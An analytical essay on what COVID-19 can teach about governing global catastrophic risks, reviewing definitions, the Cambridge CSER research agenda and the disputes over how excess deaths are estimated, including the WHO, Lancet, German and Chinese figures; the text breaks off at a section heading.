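# Lessons from COVID-19 for governing global catastrophic risks: what research should examine

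## Why look to COVID-19 for evidence about global catastrophic risks?

COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by the virus SARS-CoV-2, spread around the world from the end of 2019 and killed millions of people. The pandemic is the largest recent test of how governments and international bodies handle a fast-moving global threat. It has therefore drawn the attention of the small research field that studies global catastrophic risks. The field usually deals with threats worse than COVID-19, such as nuclear war, extreme climate change, a supervolcanic eruption or a pandemic with a far deadlier germ, and researchers have very little direct evidence about them. Whether COVID-19 can provide such evidence depends on what counts as a global catastrophe and how far lessons from a smaller disaster apply to a larger one.

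### What counts as a global catastrophe

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) loosely defines a global catastrophic risk (GCR) as any risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The book sorts risks by scope (how many people a disaster would affect), intensity (how badly it would affect them) and probability. A GCR is at least global in scope and at least "endurable" in intensity, where "endurable" means significant harm that still leaves life worth something. The book's chart of examples puts the 1918 influenza pandemic in the global, endurable category, and COVID-19 would fit there too.

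They also give rough numbers. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify. A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points. Others have since treated the upper figures as a cut-off, as Baum (2009) already did in a review of the book, summarising the definition as roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars and upwards.

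*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, sets a much higher bar. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact" (quoted in ScienceAlert at the time). This definition, too, was later cited without its qualifier. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) cites the 2016 report for defining a GCR as any risk that plausibly leads to the loss of 10% or more of humanity.

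A tenth of the 2020 population is around 780 million people, nearly eighty times the lower threshold. A HuffPost article on the 2016 report put the toll of the 1918 influenza, the deadliest pandemic of the twentieth century, at up to one person in twenty worldwide, which is below a tenth. The same article put the Black Death nearer to one in six, which is well above it, although other estimates are about a tenth. COVID-19 killed more than ten million people on most estimates of its full toll, but far fewer than 780 million. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024), a Cambridge research agenda for studying the pandemic's lessons, therefore describes it as either too small to be a GCR or just large enough, depending on the definition.

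Existential risks are a narrower class. Bostrom and Cirkovic define them as threats that could extinguish intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life. Philosophers still dispute the details of the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves), for example, discusses whether it should depend on lost potential or on lost expected value. In practice, existential catastrophes differ from others because they rule out recovery. The survivors of a world war or a plague can rebuild and do better next time, but an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from experience, as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out. It is unclear whether a worldwide collapse of civilisation belongs in this class. Rhodes and Kemp treat it as a lower bound for existential risk, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world with weapons of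 mass destruction.

Governance is broader than government. In *What do we mean by 'Risk Governance'?*, the International Risk Governance Council uses the word to include the actions, processes, traditions and institutions through which people exercise authority and make decisions. Applied to GCRs, it covers the institutions, rules and decisions by which societies watch for such risks, prevent them and respond to them. Treaties and bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) are obvious examples. Rhodes and Kemp also count scientific networks, campaign groups, companies and the media, because expert networks provide most of the existing governance for some hazards, such as supervolcanoes.

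### The pandemic in outline

In December 2019 doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. Chinese scientists identified a new coronavirus, and its genome sequence was public by mid-January 2020. On 30 January the WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, which set binding rules on how states report health threats. By 11 March, when the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, the virus was spreading widely in Europe and North America. Many governments closed schools, workplaces and borders and told people to stay at home. Britain began mass vaccination in December 2020, and billions of people elsewhere were vaccinated later. New variants, Delta and then Omicron, drove further waves through 2021 and 2022. The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May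 2023, though the virus still circulates.

### The case for learning from it

Rietveld and colleagues start from the premise that global catastrophes are, fortunately, rare, so anyone who wants empirical evidence about them has to study smaller disasters.

How rare global catastrophes are depends on the death toll used to define them. They are clearly rare if the threshold is a tenth of humanity. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues point out in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to a committee of the British Parliament, that nobody alive has experienced such an event, and they cite the Black Death and a prehistoric population crash as examples. But catastrophes are not rare if the threshold is ten million deaths, the figure Bostrom and Cirkovic use. They list the two world wars, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the 1918 influenza, and say they could add innumerable others. By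 that definition, the twentieth century alone offers plenty of evidence, so scarcity by itself is no reason to study COVID-19 rather than earlier catastrophes.

Rietveld and colleagues judge that COVID-19 has more structural similarities to the catastrophes people are likely to face in the coming decades than the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, industrial accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima, or natural disasters such as the prehistoric eruption of Toba. They offer little argument for this, but the reasons are easy to reconstruct. The Black Death struck a world without germ theory, vaccines or any international health body. Chernobyl began at one plant, and one government made the most important decisions in the first days. COVID-19 confronted nearly every government with the same problem within a few weeks, in a world with modern science, air travel, global supply chains and an international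 organisation responsible for warning them.

Avin and colleagues break an extreme risk into three parts: a critical system that people need for survival and that the threat damages, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it. For a disease, the critical system is the human body, and the damage is catastrophic when a large percentage of those infected die. Travel and human contact spread the disease, and the failure is not identifying and containing the outbreak quickly enough. COVID-19 fully showed both the worldwide spread and the failure to contain it, but it was not lethal enough to be catastrophic in this sense. If that is right, the pandemic is good evidence about how a threat spreads worldwide and why institutions do not stop it, but much poorer evidence about what happens once a critical system has broken down.

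COVID-19 is also useful evidence because the world already had substantial resources for handling pandemics. Rietveld and colleagues write that pandemics stand out among GCRs for how well prepared the world is, "at least in principle". National health services, research laboratories, investment channels and international monitoring were all in place before 2020, and they far exceed what anyone could use against an approaching asteroid, for example. If governments failed despite these resources, they will presumably do worse against a hazard for which they have built almost nothing.

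Rhodes and Kemp's survey, first published in 2019, found more international governance for disease than for supervolcanoes or solar geoengineering. For disease, they found three international organisations, covering human health, animal health, and food and agriculture, each with its own legal instruments. They also found alert networks and more than 800 centres in 80 countries that work with the WHO. Supervolcanoes had expert networks and research institutes, but no global organisation with a mandate to manage the risk and no standard international system of alert levels. Solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, had no explicit international governance.

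Though this inference from the well-governed risk to the neglected ones is appealing, I would not rely heavily on it, for reasons apparent in the same survey.

Institutions responsible for pandemics existed before COVID-19, so the failures of 2020 cannot be explained by their absence. With a supervolcano, a lack of responsible institutions could also explain failure, in addition to everything that went wrong with COVID-19. The institutions for disease did have visible gaps in 2019. Many countries could not contain a serious outbreak, and states tended to protect their own populations first, as they had in the influenza pandemic of 2009. Pandemics are also not clearly the most governed risk, since climate change and nuclear weapons have many treaties and organisations of their own, although Rhodes and Kemp judge the coverage of both inadequate, largely for lack of enforcement. Nor does having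 few institutions always lead to poor performance. Rhodes and Kemp call the arrangements for asteroids minimal, but find that the technical side, mostly tracking objects and working out how to deflect them, seems to function well.

### The objection from low lethality

Lessons from COVID-19 could mislead, because a disaster that killed hundreds of millions might differ in kind. COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, and throughout the pandemic shops had food, power stations ran, and most states kept order.

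The Cambridge agenda comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which works on risks of human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. In May 2020, CSER said it did not consider the pandemic a risk on that scale. It still called the crisis a "vital case study" of how humanity responds to global risks, and thought that it exposed a lack of preparedness for nuclear war and climate change as well as for disease. This is consistent with the later agenda's remark that COVID-19 might just count as a GCR, because extinction and collapse are a far higher bar than ten million deaths.

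The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, published in March 2020. He did not think COVID-19 was a plausible existential threat, but he saw a reason to study it quickly. He argued that people learn mostly by trial and error, and only while the last error is still painful, which may be no longer than a couple of election cycles. By that December, *Apocalypse Now?* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2020) had used the framework of existential risk to examine why international law and institutions had fallen short.

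The objection remains even if we grant the premise. Rietveld and colleagues note that working from home succeeded surprisingly often, at least in richer countries, thanks to delivery services and videoconferencing. Companies also developed vaccines remarkably quickly. These successes depended on electricity, networks, laboratories and people willing to turn up and run them. In a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, many of those people would be dead, ill, or at home looking after someone, and COVID-19 gives almost no information about how long the rest would keep these systems running.

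*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence: prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which stops it from reaching a global scale; and resilience, which lets humanity survive even a global catastrophe. The pandemic tested the first two layers, and SARS-CoV-2 got through both. It put little strain on resilience in the paper's sense, since human survival was never in doubt.

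COVID-19 could make future catastrophes look either safer or more dangerous than they would be. Rietveld and colleagues cite some evidence that people followed public health rules more closely when they were more afraid of the virus, and less closely as the fear wore off. A much deadlier disease would frighten people more and for longer, so governments might close borders sooner and fewer people might resist. Simply extrapolating from the disputes over masks and lockdowns could therefore lead someone to underestimate compliance, even while overestimating how well the food supply would hold up.

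The objection is weakest for the opening weeks. In early 2020 officials did not know how lethal the virus was, and Rietveld and colleagues describe considerable uncertainty about how it compared with influenza. A government at the start of a pandemic many times worse might have received much the same reports, although a disease that killed half its patients would presumably alarm doctors sooner. Because nobody had yet established that COVID-19's fatality rate was low, the rate could hardly have affected how officials weighed an uncertain warning or whether states told each other what they knew.

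To study the aftermath of mass death, researchers have to look beyond COVID-19. The Black Death is a better case for this purpose because it killed somewhere between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's people. European civilisation did not collapse. However, medieval Europe resembles a modern society far less than the world of 2020 does, since most of its people grew food and it had no power grid to fail.

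## What does the Cambridge research agenda ask?

If COVID-19 is mainly evidence about how a threat spreads and why institutions fail to stop it, then researchers have to study particular decisions. Rietveld and colleagues build their agenda around them. The five researchers, all at CSER, published a first version in 2022 and a second in January 2024. They call a decision, or a failure to decide, an "inflection point" if it markedly changed the course of the pandemic, and they include decisions from the years before the virus appeared. They have four questions about any such point:

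1. Which decisions and actions shaped the pandemic, who took them, and in what circumstances?
2. Were they inevitable, or were other options open?
3. What would probably have happened if the decision-makers had chosen differently?
4. What changes in policy, preparedness or implementation would have made a better response possible?

The third question calls for a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened under a different decision. Nobody can rerun history, but the agenda seeks to make such accounts credible by keeping them clear and plausible.

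### The grid

Rietveld and colleagues look for inflection points in four clusters that they believe largely determined the death toll: preparedness, early action, vaccines, and non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) such as distancing, masks and closures. In each cluster, they examine what information people had, how officials made decisions, whether countries had the capacity to carry them out, and how leaders communicated with the public.

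The result is a grid of sixteen cells with 45 numbered questions, many of which combine several questions. The table paraphrases one question from each cell. The brackets give the number of questions in the cell and how much the researchers thought they already knew about it.

| | Information | Decision-making | Implementation | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparedness** | What did pandemic exercises reveal? (4; moderate) | Did governments follow up on the exercises, and if not, why not? (3; high) | Did exercises lead to new stockpiles or other capacity? (2; limited) | Did leaders tell the public about pandemic risk? (2; high) |
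| **Early action** | What did experts assume about transmission and lethality? (5; medium) | Which containment measures did decision-makers choose, and how? (1; medium) | Could countries close borders, trace contacts and support people in isolation? (3; limited) | How did leaders explain the first measures? (2; medium) |
| **Vaccines** | Where does misinformation start, and how much does it reduce uptake? (5; high) | How did governments decide whether to join COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing scheme? (3; limited) | What held up the roll-out? (2; medium) | No numbered question (0; high) |
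| **NPIs** | What did people know beforehand about how well NPIs work? (3; medium) | What would an ideal timeline of measures have looked like? (4; medium) | Why could some countries implement NPIs when others could not? (3; moderate) | How did governments respond to resistance over masks and lockdowns? (3; medium) |

The early-action cluster runs from December 2019 to the summer or early autumn of 2020, including the attempt to contain the virus near its source and the first lockdowns. A lockdown in November 2020 therefore belongs to a different cluster from one in March. This separation makes some sense, because by November governments had data on what worked and many people were tired of the rules.

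### One cell worked through

"Decision-making in early action" has only one numbered question, about which containment measures decision-makers chose and how they chose them. In the commentary, Rietveld and colleagues add that China could have stopped commercial flights out of the country earlier and that other countries could have closed their borders sooner. They also ask why the WHO did not follow the precautionary principle, which here would have meant assuming that a new germ passes from person to person until evidence shows otherwise.

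A researcher who treats the WHO's choice as a possible inflection point would have to establish who made it and in what circumstances. For that she would need the neighbouring cell on information, which covers what experts assumed about the virus and how they conveyed this to decision-makers. She would also have to show that the choice was not inevitable by finding out whether anyone at the WHO argued for the cautious assumption and, if so, what outweighed it. The agenda leaves open the possibility that the WHO applied the principle but gave other considerations more weight.

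Working out the consequences is harder, because the effect of a WHO warning would have depended on how governments responded and whether they could test people and trace their contacts. Citing the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review, Rietveld and colleagues argue that caution would have done far less harm than delay, but they do not estimate how many lives it would have saved. One possible policy change is a standing WHO rule to presume human transmission in any outbreak of a new respiratory germ. Such a rule would produce false alarms, and none of the 45 questions covers the harm those would cause.

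The commentary also suggests a better test, which is to compare countries that had similar information but acted differently. Several Asian countries, Australia and New Zealand acted early, while most European governments waited. Comparing them would probably reveal more about early action than reasoning about the WHO alone, although other differences between the countries would complicate the comparison. Australia, for example, is an island, and since 2016 it had run a research partnership to prepare for infectious disease emergencies. Rietveld and colleagues use countries only as examples and do not aim for firm conclusions about any of them, though they would welcome such work from others.

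The Cambridge research agenda proposes two ways for other researchers to take up its questions. One is to use expert judgement, for instance through the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The other is for a group of researchers to collect data systematically.

The Cambridge research agenda does not match its questions to research methods, although some matches are easy. Data can show which strategies led to high vaccination rates. Documents and interviews can shed light on the WHO's reasoning in January 2020. Interviews were central to CSER's own project, as Rietveld explains in CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021). A Delphi panel seems poorly suited to that kind of question, because many of the best-qualified experts advised governments or the WHO in 2020 and would be judging their own advice.

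### Ratings and the "lost months"

Rietveld and colleagues rated their knowledge as high in four cells, limited in three, and medium or moderate in the other nine. Two of the limited cells concern implementation, which is whether countries had the means to do what their plans or leaders called for. The third covers vaccine decisions, including who would get doses first.

They do not explain how they arrived at the ratings, and some are hard to reconcile with the text. For example, they rate their knowledge of communication before the pandemic as high, but the commentary offers only "preliminary information" that few governments ran campaigns about pandemic risk. The ratings show where they wanted help more reliably than how much anyone knew.

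The Cambridge research agenda concludes that January and February 2020 were "lost months", in which many parts of the world took little early action and missed the chance to contain the virus. It attributes this to complacency and a wait-and-see approach. The judgement is preliminary because it draws on a first survey of secondary sources and some early interviews.

It also combines a claim about what governments did in those weeks, which anyone can check, with a claim that faster action would have contained the virus. The second is much harder to establish because it is a counterfactual, the kind of claim the project set out to test. Rietveld and colleagues themselves describe uncertainty at the time about how the virus passed between people and how often people without symptoms spread it. If such spread was common enough, faster action might only have delayed the pandemic. A delay could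 still have saved many lives, but the world would not have missed a chance to stop the pandemic.

### What the grid leaves out

All four clusters end with a question about the lessons of COVID-19 for other catastrophic risks, but the agenda gives no method for answering these questions. Rietveld and colleagues think that lessons about viral spread, masks and distancing have little relevance to climate change or AI, and they note that climate change unfolds much more slowly than a pandemic. They expect lessons about governance, communication and preparedness to apply to other risks.

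That is a reasonable guess, but it needs testing. In the 2021 interview with CSER, Rietveld called broad governance lessons "almost by definition transferable", which assumes the answer. Lessons can fail to transfer. For example, rules that make governments share outbreak data faster might have saved lives in January 2020, but they would do little about carbon emissions, because governments have had the essential data for decades. The agenda calls the study of what happened "phase one". Working out what transfers would presumably be phase two, but there is no description of one.

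The agenda does not treat counting deaths as a research problem either, although deaths are its main measure. It describes an inflection point as something that raised or lowered the death toll. As of March 2022, Rietveld and colleagues give at least 6 million registered deaths and a possible total, from *The Economist*, of nearly 17 million. None of the 45 questions is about how to close that gap of some 11 million. The uncertainty affects nearly everything else in the grid, because a country that tests few people and registers few deaths will look successful in any comparison based on official figures.

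The agenda has no separate cluster for coordination between states. It covers the topic under preparedness (building shared capacity for exercises), early action (information-sharing networks and the failure of the G7, G20 and UN to lead) and vaccines (COVAX and donated doses). A researcher using the grid could easily study uncoordinated border closures and the rush to buy vaccines as separate problems, although the same "my country first" instinct may lie behind both.

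Yet two of the five researchers later emphasised coordination. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) summarise the agenda as arguing that greater global coordination would probably have changed the pandemic's course in many of the agenda's four areas.

The agenda also hardly covers prevention, one of the three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe. None of its numbered questions concerns how the virus first infected people or how to stop another one from doing so. Rietveld and colleagues mention research into the virus's origins only as work that others are doing. The agenda thoroughly covers response, another of those layers.

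Two peer reviewers, Ortwin Renn and Stephen Hanney, approved the version that Rietveld and colleagues published in 2024. Both have also written about COVID-19, and their papers divide the subject differently. In *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, Hanney, Straus and Holmes (2022) credit new and repurposed drugs, along with vaccines, with averting millions of deaths. They also describe unprecedented waste, with many trials testing the same drugs on too few patients to give a clear answer. The Cambridge grid has no questions about treatments or drug trials, and the commentary mentions antiviral drugs only in passing.

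*COVID-19 risk governance* (Collins, Florin and Renn, 2020) sorts the response under five headings: technical assessment, risk perception, evaluation, management and communication. The Cambridge grid has rough equivalents for most of these but no column for risk perception, which comes up mainly when the commentary discusses why people obeyed the rules. This omission matters for the early weeks, when officials' sense of the danger may have mattered as much as the information they had.

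### The forum's questions from 2020

Some of what the grid lacks had come up two years earlier on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In *What questions could COVID-19 provide evidence on ...?*, posted on 27 March 2020, MichaelA (2020) asked other users for research questions that the pandemic would provide evidence on. The thread was short, and MichaelA supplied most of the questions.

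One question was how far to trust governments, mainstream experts, news sources and clever outsiders. MichaelA leaned towards expecting less of governments and more of the forum's own community. Parts of that community had warned about COVID-19 early, but MichaelA worried that this success was a fluke.

Another was about warning shots, harmful events short of the worst case that could prompt preparation for something worse. MichaelA wondered whether COVID-19 would lead society to prepare for other unlikely disasters or only for more pandemics. MichaelA also quoted Nick Beckstead's 2015 remark that people often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for biosecurity, but that it served much less as a warning about nuclear weapons.

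MichaelA also asked how long attention to pandemics would last, and whether it helps to have good ideas "lying around" before a crisis. MichaelA wondered whether governments and journalists had turned to institutes such as CSER because of their years of earlier work, or whether people who switched into the field in 2020 could have had the same influence. Another user asked about monitoring disease without infringing civil liberties.

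The forum's list is much narrower than the Cambridge agenda. It is meant to guide one movement's priorities and dates from about two weeks after the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic. It does not cover vaccines, how deaths are counted or cooperation between states.

On transfer, however, MichaelA's question is better. He asked whether society *does* generalise from one disaster to another, which researchers can check by comparing budgets, laws and plans for other hazards before and after 2020. Rietveld and colleagues ask what people *can* learn from COVID-19 about other risks, and almost any answer to that is defensible. They do say it is crucial that the lessons lead to lasting change, and they warn that chances to change attitudes are rare, but none of their 45 questions is about whether governments are changing.

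### Results so far

Some people doubted that another study was the best use of effort. *Never Again*, a later proposal on the same forum, called for a detailed investigation of the global response, including what governments could have done with what they knew at the time. One reply pointed out that CSER was already running a roughly similar project. Another noted that retrospectives already existed, and suggested weighing the value of new analysis against the value of building the political will to carry out the existing recommendations.

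The Cambridge agenda's own history partly supports this objection. High-level panels reviewed SARS, the 2009 influenza, MERS and Ebola and gave governments detailed advice, but governments often did too little with it. The objection is weakest against research into why governments fail to act on such advice, and the agenda does ask why they failed to follow up on their pandemic exercises.

CSER does not appear to have published answers to its questions. The project's web page, *Lessons from COVID-19*, describes a first stage of mapping decision points and assessing counterfactuals, but lists no findings. When Sundaram and Mani discussed the pandemic's lessons in May 2025, they cited the 2022 version of the agenda and no later results from the project. Most of the evidence on the agenda's questions therefore comes from official inquiries, epidemiologists and economists, and little of it was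 produced with global catastrophic risk in mind.

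## How many people died, and why do the estimates differ?

Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 for the years 2020 to 2023. WHO put the pandemic's toll for the same years at 22.1 million in a news release, *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (13 May 2026). COVID-19 meets Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe, ten million deaths, by WHO's figure but not by the governments' figure.

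Reported counts are too low, partly because countries that test few people find few cases, and doctors in different countries follow different rules about when to write COVID-19 on a death certificate. Some governments may also have hidden deaths. King's College London's *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* (2026) reports research suggesting that more than half of the world's governments may have manipulated their official data. Researchers estimating the full toll therefore usually count all deaths, whatever the stated cause.

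### Observed minus expected

Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number that would have occurred without the pandemic. It includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, and people who died because a hospital was full or a clinic had closed. It is also a net figure, so if distancing stops influenza from spreading, the influenza deaths it prevents offset some of the deaths from COVID-19.

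Researchers estimate expected deaths, known as the baseline, from deaths in earlier years, and their choice of method can greatly change the excess. Suppose a country registered 100,000 deaths in 2015 and 2,000 more each year after that, reaching 108,000 in 2019, because its population was ageing. In 2020 it registers 120,000. The average of the five earlier years is 104,000, which gives an excess of 16,000. A straight line through the same five years takes the rise into account and predicts 110,000 deaths for 2020, which gives an excess of 10,000. In a country where deaths had been falling, using the average would make the excess too low.

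| | Deaths rising before 2020 | Deaths falling before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 2015 and 2019 | 100,000 and 108,000 | 108,000 and 100,000 |
| Deaths in 2020 | 120,000 | 108,000 |
| Expected, five-year average | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| Expected, trend line | 110,000 | 98,000 |
| **Excess, five-year average** | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| **Excess, trend line** | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The error from using a flat average also grows over time. By 2023 the trend in the first country would reach 116,000 deaths, so measuring against the average would show 12,000 excess deaths even if the pandemic killed no one that year.

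A trend line has a different weakness in that one unusual year can tilt it. If the first country had had a mild winter and registered 103,000 deaths in 2019 instead of 108,000, the line would give 106,000 expected deaths for 2020. The estimated excess would rise from 10,000 to 14,000, even though the number of deaths in 2020 was the same.

To compare countries, researchers often divide excess deaths by expected deaths. This ratio, called the P-score, is 9% in the first country on the trend baseline.

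### Countries that do not register most deaths

All this assumes that deaths were counted. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) could find monthly national death totals for only 100 countries when they produced the WHO's first global estimate, which covered 2020 and 2021 (*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*). These included 51 of the 53 countries in the WHO's European region, but only 6 of 47 in the African region and 2 of 11 in the South-East Asia region.

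They filled most of the gaps with a regression model. In the countries with data, they estimated how mortality varied with the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that were positive, the strictness of containment measures and the temperature. They also included whether a country was rich and how much diabetes and heart disease it had before the pandemic. They then applied those relationships to the countries without data.

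These results may be unreliable because the countries with data are disproportionately rich, and a reported death rate is much less informative where few people can get a test. Msemburi and colleagues advise the greatest caution about them, but add that the undercounts they infer are within the range they see in countries with full data.

The study's estimate for India was scaled up from records for 17 of the 36 states and union territories, on the assumption that these places accounted for the same share of the country's deaths as before the pandemic. This gave 4.74 million excess deaths, with a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million. India makes up nearly a third of the study's world total, and the width of its range, about 3 million, is more than half the number of deaths that all countries had reported by then.

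Field studies offer a partial check on modelled estimates. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* estimates 6,900 excess deaths among people aged 30 and over from 2020 to 2022, and the WHO's model gives 7,900 at all ages for 2020 and 2021. Both ranges run from under 2,000 to about 15,000, so the similarity between the two estimates is only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

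*Estimating excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Oduor, Audi and colleagues, 2023) drew on a project in Kenya whose field workers have visited the same communities two or three times a year since 2006. They record deaths and conduct verbal autopsies, in which they ask relatives about the final illness. Such projects cover few places, and the pandemic's toll varied from place to place. *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings*, which relied on well-informed local people to list the dead, found deaths 39% above normal in an urban community and 447% above normal in a rural one, although the researchers had thought it reasonable to expect the reverse pattern. An estimate for the whole of Sudan would therefore depend heavily on which of these communities it was scaled up from.

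### The WHO's estimate for 2020 to 2023

WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), the full report behind the May 2026 figure, gives a central estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths, with a range of 20.6 to 23.6 million. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, when the Delta variant spread and many health systems came under severe strain, and fell to 3.3 million by 2023. Deaths were 6.2% above the expected level in 2020 and 17.9% above it in 2021. These percentages imply roughly 3.6 million excess deaths in 2020, which leaves a little under 5 million of the total for 2022.

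Official counts of COVID-19 deaths became less informative over time. For each reported death, there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine in 2023. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) attributes the later part of this rise largely to under-reporting as countries stopped testing. The WHO cannot say precisely how many of the unreported deaths were caused by the virus and how many by the disruption around it.

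The South-East Asia region, which includes India, had 27% of the excess deaths. The Americas, Europe and the Western Pacific had about 20% each, and the African and Eastern Mediterranean regions about 7% each. The Americas and Europe had the highest death rates in 2020, and South-East Asia caught up with them in 2021. In parts of the Western Pacific, strict containment kept deaths low for two years, but they rose in 2022 as governments relaxed the rules and Omicron spread.

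Nearly two-thirds of the dead were 65 or older, and about 3% were under 25. Men made up 57%. In 2021 the excess death rate among people aged 85 and over was more than ten times the rate among people in their late fifties.

Because age matters so much, a country with many old people can have a high death rate even if it protected each age group fairly well. WHO therefore also calculates rates as if every population had the same age structure. On this measure Europe looks considerably better, while Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and poorer countries in general look worse. However, no low-income country had a count of even half its deaths for these years. Poor countries plausibly suffered more than their raw death rates suggest, but for the poorest of them this claim depends entirely on modelling.

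### Why two estimates for the same years disagree

Msemburi and colleagues put the death toll for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in *The Lancet* the same year as their estimate, gives 18.2 million for the same period.

| Estimate | Years | Reported deaths | Excess deaths | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2022 | 2020–21 | 5.42 million | 14.83 million | 13.23–16.58 million |
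| *The Lancet*, 2022 | 2020–21 | 5.94 million | 18.2 million | 17.1–19.6 million |
| WHO, 2026 | 2020–23 | 7.0 million | 22.1 million | 20.6–23.6 million |

The first two ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them must be too narrow. This is a common problem with modelled figures. The range reflects how uncertain the answer is if the model is right, but usually includes little of the uncertainty about the model itself. The newer WHO figures imply about 14 million deaths for 2020 and 2021, which is no closer to *The Lancet*'s estimate.

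Part of the gap between estimates comes from the places with the least data. *The impact of COVID-19 on all-cause mortality and life expectancy*, a South African study, notes that the WHO's African region had reported about 150,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while the group behind *The Lancet*'s estimate suggested that the true toll there may have passed 2.1 million. The WHO's 2026 figures give the region only about 1.5 million excess deaths over all four years. Few African countries have a death register that could show which estimate is closer.

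### Germany and the baseline

The WHO's standard method at first put Germany's excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 195,000, which was much too high, even though Germany has excellent death records. Msemburi and colleagues explain that the WHO routinely scales up a country's figures if it thinks the register has missed some deaths, and that it had done this to the German figures for 2016 to 2018. This made the 2019 figure look like a dip. The method fitted a flexible curve to the yearly totals, and the curve continued the dip into 2020 and 2021, which made expected deaths too low and excess deaths too high.

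The researchers went back to the unadjusted counts and fitted a straight line. This change in method alone cut the estimate of excess deaths by more than a third, to 122,000, which was below the original range of 161,000 to 229,000.

The correction seems right, but the WHO changed its method for Germany only after seeing a result it found implausible. It revisited Sweden's figure in a similar way. Ioannidis and colleagues, cited in a later review of Chinese studies, list corrections made without preset rules among the weaknesses of excess-death estimates. An error like this is easier to catch in Germany, where good records make an odd result stand out, than in a country where past deaths are themselves estimated.

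### China and the missing death count

China kept infections very low until December 2022, when it abandoned its zero-COVID policy of mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. Around nine in ten people on the mainland then caught the virus within weeks. The authorities confirmed about 81,000 deaths, all of them in hospitals. Peer-reviewed national estimates of excess deaths in that wave range from 0.71 to 1.87 million, according to *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

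None of these national studies had access to official death records. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang and colleagues) used the volume of online searches for mourning and funeral terms. Jha and colleagues surveyed a national sample of people about deaths in their families. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined online search data with obituaries from three universities and looked only at people aged 30 and over.

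| Study | Period | Estimated deaths | Expected deaths | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | December–February | 2.91 million | 2.20 million | 0.71 million |
| Jha and colleagues | December–January | 2.70 million | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | December–January | 3.17 million | 1.30 million | 1.87 million |

Huang's high number of expected deaths explains only part of its low result, though Fung and colleagues attribute the result to it. The number is high partly because Huang's period is a month longer than the others. Over December and January alone, Huang's expected deaths would be about 1.5 million, 0.16 million more than Jha's, while the two studies' excess figures differ by 0.64 million. Expected deaths therefore explain about a quarter of the difference between these two studies, and even less of the difference between Huang and Xiao. The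 rest comes from disagreement about how many people actually died.

Both methods of estimating that number are unreliable. One uses obituaries published by universities, but academics are not typical of Chinese citizens. The other uses searches for funeral terms, which people may make more often when the news is full of death, whether or not anyone they know has died. Xiao's own range is 0.71 to 4.43 million deaths.

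Two studies did use official records, from one town and one district in Shanghai. Deaths there were 154% and 174% above expected, larger increases than in any of the three national studies in the table. These two studies are the best evidence available on the wave, but they cover only a small part of one city.

The baseline matters far more for the three years before the wave. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* cites a calculation of over four million excess deaths by the end of 2022, using the flat average for 2015 to 2019 as the baseline for each year. Huang and colleagues found 1.48 million *fewer* deaths than expected between January 2020 and November 2022. A flat average is a poor baseline because China's population is ageing quickly, and most of the four million is probably the same artefact as in the made-up country above. The search data are weak evidence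 too, but they are at least consistent with China having very little COVID-19 until the last weeks of 2022.

### What happened where the records are good

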